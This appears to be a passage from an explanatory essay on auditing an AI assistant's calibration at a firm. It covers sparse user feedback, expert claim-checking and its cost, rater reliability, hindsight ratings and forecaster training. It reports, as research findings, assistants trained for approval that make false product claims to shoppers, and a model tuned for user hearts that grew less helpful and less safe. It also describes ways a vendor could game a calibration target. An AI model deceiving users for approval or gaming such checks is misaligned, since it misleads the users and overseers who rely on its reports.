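| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| 10% | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| 56% | 180 | 560 | 24% |

From the first row, the firm would conclude that its assistant was perfectly calibrated. Thumbs ratings would give the correct 75% only if employees happened to rate 6% of the errors they noticed.

These click rates are invented, and real ones may be lower. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot received a heart, the reaction they used for training. At that rate, our firm would get nine thumbs up in a month.

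The third row is less extreme than it looks. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployment in which users' ratings suggested that 34% of answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. In that deployment, some kinds of interaction were more than 28 times as likely as others to receive feedback.

Their correction starts by grouping conversations by topic. Suppose 80% of questions are about contracts and 20% are about markets. The contract questions get 20 feedback clicks, 18 of them positive, while the market questions get 80, 40 of them positive. The raw approval rate is 58%, but weighting each topic by its share of questions gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

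This works only if, within a topic, people are equally likely to click on good and bad answers. The paper's best method drops that assumption and uses the company's rough knowledge of how often people click and how far dislikes outnumber likes. On simulated feedback, it missed the true figure by 4 to 13 points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average. Similar methods without that knowledge missed by 22 to 33 points, because the same clicks could come from a good assistant with irritable users or a bad one with patient users.

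Even a perfect correction would only take our firm back to the first row, because it estimates how many answers people would find satisfactory. Here that is 90% of answers, including 1,500 with errors that nobody noticed.

User satisfaction can also be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations that risked disempowering the user, for example by distorting their view of reality, had a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general.

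Written complaints contain more information than clicks. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 109 conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, though seldom praise. Some users praised the model for going along with inappropriate requests, which made praise a poor guide. Training on the content of complaints improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

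Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such results understate the quality of the feedback because the grading is flawed. In their tests, models that saw the user's feedback fixed the problem significantly more often than models that didn't, but AI judges frequently preferred the answer that was still wrong.

The earlier study may show the same problem. Its reward model scored answers written to address a complaint higher than answers written from scratch 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't.

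Our firm should therefore keep the comments and treat them as leads. If three employees complain about figures for Polish warehousing, an expert should check them. But the firm shouldn't add these cases to its random sample, because employees singled them out for looking wrong.

### Asking people only what they can answer

An analyst who gets the figure "€2.4 billion" from a model can tell whether it helped her finish a slide, but often can't tell whether it was true. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating combines usefulness and correctness. It is better to ask the user whether the answer was useful, and to ask someone with access to the sources whether it was correct.

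Adding a second question for the same person wouldn't be enough, because when Hosking and colleagues asked workers specifically about factual errors, the workers still missed most of those in assertive answers. The checker should therefore see each claim on its own, in neutral wording, beside the document that is supposed to support it. For example, "The market is worth €2.4 billion, is growing by 8% a year and has three main suppliers" becomes three claims, so the checker can mark one false without rejecting the others.

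*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) shows how to turn separate judgments into preference data. If the documents contain the answer to a legal question, the method compares two responses on whether they attempt an answer, are supported by the documents, are correct, and are complete, in that order. The first criterion on which they differ decides the winner, so completeness can't make up for an error. If the documents don't contain the answer, a response that abstains beats one that attempts an answer. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner, and the researchers discarded the ties.

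Checkers also need a way to say that they don't know. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often answer without holding an opinion, and this applies to facts as well as values. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Both bad / cannot judge", and considered length, fluency and politeness only to break ties. A firm would do better to split that label, because "both bad" is a judgment of the assistant's answers, while "cannot judge" means the checker couldn't assess them.

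How an audit handles claims that experts can't settle can also affect its result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) discards pairs when an annotator can't determine which answer is better. That is reasonable for training data, but discarding unsettled claims from an audit could hide the worst fabrications, which may be the hardest to check. Suppose our firm had to draw 120 claims to get 100 that its experts could settle. The share of true claims would be 79% (95 of 120) if the other 20 were all true, and 63% (75 of 120) if they were all false. The assistant is overconfident in either case, so the unsettled claims don't change the conclusion here.

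Checkers should also be able to flag verdicts they are unsure of. When annotators in *VeriTrail* (2025) checked claims against news articles, they agreed less often on claims where at least one of them had expressed uncertainty. The firm can prioritize flagged claims for review by a second expert.

### How many hours it takes

Published studies give very different times for checking, mainly because some annotators had the evidence in front of them and others had to find it:

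| Task | Minutes per item | Hours for 120 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick true-or-false labels | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One claim, with up to ten web pages supplied | 3 | 6 |
| One sentence, with the annotator finding the evidence | 12 | 24 |
| Comparing three answers, with fact-checking | 12 | 24 |
| An expert reviewing a whole answer and its sources | 14 | 28 |

The first row comes from *MUCH* (2025), where people labeled about 350 claims an hour. The second comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), where three annotators each judged 1,952 claims in a total of 294 hours. They marked only 20 claims as unclear. A firm should expect a much higher share of unclear claims on questions like the size of a niche market.

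The third row is a minimum. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), one document of about 20 sentences took more than four hours, most of it spent finding evidence. The last two rows are from *Cheems* (2025), which used professional annotators, and *ExpertQA* (2023), which recruited people with formal education and at least three years' work in their field.

Suppose half of our firm's 120 claims come with a source and take 3 minutes each to check, while the rest take 12. One expert then needs 15 hours, and two experts checking independently need 30. If they disagree about 20 claims and a third expert spends 12 minutes on each, the total is 34 hours a month. That is about a fifth of one full-time job, which a large company can afford but a small one may not be able to.

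The cheapest way to reduce the cost of checking is to make the assistant cite a specific page for each claim. AI can also help reviewers find evidence. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could use search engines and other companies' AI models, under strict guidelines. In *MUCH*, labeling a dataset with GPT models cost about $50, while people would have needed roughly 100 hours. But an AI checker may make the same mistakes as the assistant, so experts should still judge part of the sample without its help.

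### Checking the checkers

Experts also make mistakes, and some pay less attention than others. A firm can measure how accurate each expert is by mixing in a few questions whose answers it knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this with 90 online annotators, who earned a bonus if they got all the known questions right. Those who did were also more accurate on the other questions. Known questions that resembled the ordinary ones identified careful annotators better than questions with built-in instructions.

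The researchers chose realistic questions that a reward model was almost certain how to answer. Our firm shouldn't copy that step. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favor stated confidence, so raters who share that preference could score best on a test built this way. Questions the firm has already settled, such as the notice period in a signed contract, are safer. The test should include some difficult ones too, because easy questions measure attention more than expertise.

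The firm can then give more weight to people with better records. Suppose one checker has been right on 90% of the known claims and says a new claim is false, while two who have been right on 60% say it is true. A majority vote goes with the two. But if the three make their mistakes independently, and true and false claims are equally common, the odds that the claim is false are

(0.9/0.1) ÷ [(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4)] = 9 ÷ 2.25 = 4

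or 4 to 1, which is 80%. Weighting the votes in simple proportion to accuracy would have been too timid, since 0.6 + 0.6 still beats 0.9.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses such weights in training. It estimates each rater's reliability, measures how strongly the reliable raters agree about a pair of answers, and trains the model more heavily on pairs where they agree. The choice of raters can matter a lot. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from one dataset, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. But people can agree because they share a bias, so known answers are a better basis for weights than agreement alone.

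The firm can test whether raters are biased toward confident wording by taking claims it has already checked, writing a confident and a hedged version of each, and showing each version to a random half of the raters. Raters should prefer the confident version when the evidence is conclusive and the hedged one when it isn't. Those who score the confident version higher in both cases are responding to tone.

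Measuring a rater's bias toward confident claims can take months. Suppose a rater judges 40 flat claims and 40 hedged ones, and accepts 80% of the flat claims and 60% of the hedged ones, although the same share of each is true. The 20-point difference is about as large as the margin of error. With ten raters, the margin for the group falls to about 6 points, so the firm can measure its staff's average bias within weeks, while a reliable figure for one person may take months. The firm should also spread the pairs of flat and hedged claims over the day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in a rater's state during the work may systematically distort their labels.

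*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests a use for the results. It reduces a reward model's bias toward a feature by adding training pairs in which the answer with that feature is rejected. To apply this to confidence, the firm would need pairs in which the unhedged answer is rejected when the evidence is weak and pairs in which it is preferred when the evidence is strong, or the model will learn to hedge everything.

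### Rating again once the outcome is known

People who rate an answer as soon as they have read it have to predict how well it will serve them, and the answer itself influences that prediction. In Liang, Hu and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025), the earlier project behind the shopping assistants trained for approval, the rater first sees what happened. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

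1. The assistant advises a simulated customer, who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution.
2. The customer decides what to buy.
3. A separate model simulates the result, such as a television arriving without 8K.
4. The rater judges the advice in light of that result.

If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K, the customer can still expect 8K but will receive a television without it, so the claim no longer improves the assistant's rating. According to the researchers' analysis, this holds even if the simulated results are somewhat inaccurate, as long as those results don't depend on what the assistant said.

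A larger AI model played both the customer and the rater during training. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with an assistant trained on either immediate ratings or ratings given in hindsight. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their needs, and buyers could return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
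| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing counted as a benefit of zero, so customers of the first assistant would on average have done better if they had bought nothing. Yet the first row shows almost no difference between the two assistants, so a company that compared them by asking for a rating straight after each conversation would have judged them about equally good.

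The assistant trained on hindsight ratings also did better on tests unrelated to shopping. It averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings. But shopping is an easy case, because a buyer can easily check a fact such as whether a television has 8K. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over a long time.

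For sales forecasts and similar answers, our firm can schedule a second rating for the day the accounts close, so that the rating reflects the real outcome instead of a simulated one. It should keep both ratings, since the difference between them measures how much better the answer looked at first than it turned out to be.

### What has made people better calibrated

There is good evidence that people can learn to state their confidence accurately. This evidence is about forecasters, not language models, so it is relevant to training the checkers and the employees who use their results.

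The largest test was a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, experimented on its own forecasters. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some of them to about 45 minutes of training. It taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. The training improved accuracy and calibration over the following months. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training of under an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% across four years of tournaments.

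Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 of the project's forecasts. Forecasters were overconfident by only 3 points overall, and by 1 point if they had been both trained and placed in teams. Earlier research had found political experts persistently overconfident, but those experts had no training in probability, were not rewarded for accuracy and did not get prompt, clear feedback.

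The project paid forecasters the same however accurate they were, so money doesn't explain the difference. Forecasters saw their own Brier scores and the names of the best performers, which meant they gained status by being right. The teams also worked entirely online, where a relaxed posture couldn't make anyone more persuasive. Our firm could get a similar effect by having checkers record their verdicts before discussing them.

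The forecasters' worst problem was that they didn't revisit forecasts they were certain about. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open came true only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth. The best forecasters averaged 7.8 predictions per question, while the overall average was below two. An assistant's claim can go out of date in the same way, so the log should record when the assistant made it.

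Weather forecasters got fast feedback long before the tournament. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it rained, and can learn from hundreds of such cases a year. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that US forecasters could give reliable probabilities. A checker who judges 20 claims a week and sees the agreed answers each Friday would get about 1,000 results a year, far more than a manager who waits for annual plans to succeed or fail.

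Calibration training can also lower confidence too far. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. When the analysts gave ranges, they were overconfident before the course and better calibrated after it. When they judged statements true or false, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly made analysts less confident, without making them better at knowing when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but its results are a good reason to test for underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

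### Reasons a firm might not do it

Confidentiality is the easiest obstacle, because the firm's own staff can check claims without showing its contracts to outsiders. The firm can then send the AI company only totals, for example that 14 of the 36 market claims the assistant made with 90% confidence were true. Totals are enough to adjust the assistant's stated confidence, but teaching it which claims were wrong would require the firm to share examples or train a private model.

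Disputes are harder to handle, and are best settled before anyone knows the answer. The tournament asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012, not whether his position was weak. The firm could likewise ask whether next year's edition of a named trade report will put the Polish market between €2.0 and €2.8 billion. The report may be wrong, but everyone will have agreed on how to judge the claim. The firm can group claims that remain in dispute with the unchecked ones and calculate the result both ways.

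Employees may hide errors if they think these will count against them. If the analyst has already presented "€2.4 billion" to the board, marking it false means reporting her own mistake. Random sampling helps because claims get checked without anyone having to accuse anyone. The checkers needn't know who used the answer, and the firm should keep the results out of performance reviews. Employees also need permission to say "I don't know". In Petrocelli's first experiment, this permission mattered more than having expert judges. Punishing every error may only replace bluffing with excessive caution. Kelly and Mandel cite research in which analysts were most underconfident when they were likely to be held most accountable, and suggest that vague assessments can be a way to avoid blame.

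The AI company has its own reasons to favor user satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that people who gave Meta's chatbot more hearts were more likely to keep using it, which matters to a vendor that wants its contract renewed. When the researchers trained the model with weights of 0.3 for predicted hearts, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, hearts rose by 28%, but the model's tone became bubblier and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Training too hard for hearts produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers advise against using hearts as the only signal.

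A customer can change the vendor's incentive by making renewal depend partly on the customer's own audit. The calibration gap shouldn't be the only target, because a vendor could close it by lowering every stated confidence of 90% to 75%, or by having the assistant answer only easy questions. Checking the Brier score and the share of questions answered would reveal both tricks. The customer should also draw the sample after the month ends, so the vendor can't know in advance which claims will count.

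### Firm advice with the odds attached

Managers have good reason to ask for decisive answers. If a lease offer expires on Friday, the firm must decide by then whether to sign, and a list of considerations doesn't settle that. Needless doubt also removes useful information. A well-calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on some days and 10% on others is much more helpful than an equally well-calibrated one who says 50% every day. Mellers and colleagues call this quality resolution and describe it as "appropriate decisiveness".

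The demand for decisiveness can still distort a forecast. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, note that The Weather Channel artificially avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain, perhaps because it sounds like no forecast. An assistant trained to please managers might also learn to avoid probabilities near 50%.

A recommendation can be firm without such distortion, because it depends only on whether the probability is above or below an option's break-even point. Suppose the firm can lease a refrigerated warehouse for five years or for one, and the assistant is 90% sure that demand will cover the rent. The last three columns show the average result if the true chance is 90%, 75% (as in the audit as a whole) or 39% (as in the audit's market claims).

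| Lease | Gain if demand holds | Loss if it doesn't | Break-even chance | At 90% | At 75% | At 39% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five years | €100,000 | €400,000 | 80% | +€50,000 | −€25,000 | −€205,000 |
| One year | €45,000 | €30,000 | 40% | +€37,500 | +€26,250 | −€750 |

The firm should take the five-year lease if the probability is 90%, the one-year lease if it is 75%, and neither if it is 39%. The audit's figure for markets is based on only 36 claims, but it is the most relevant of the three. An assistant that used it could write: "I wouldn't sign either lease this week. The chance that demand will cover the rent is about 40%, which is roughly where the one-year lease breaks even and far below what the five-year lease needs. If a tenant commits before Friday, I'd take the one-year lease."
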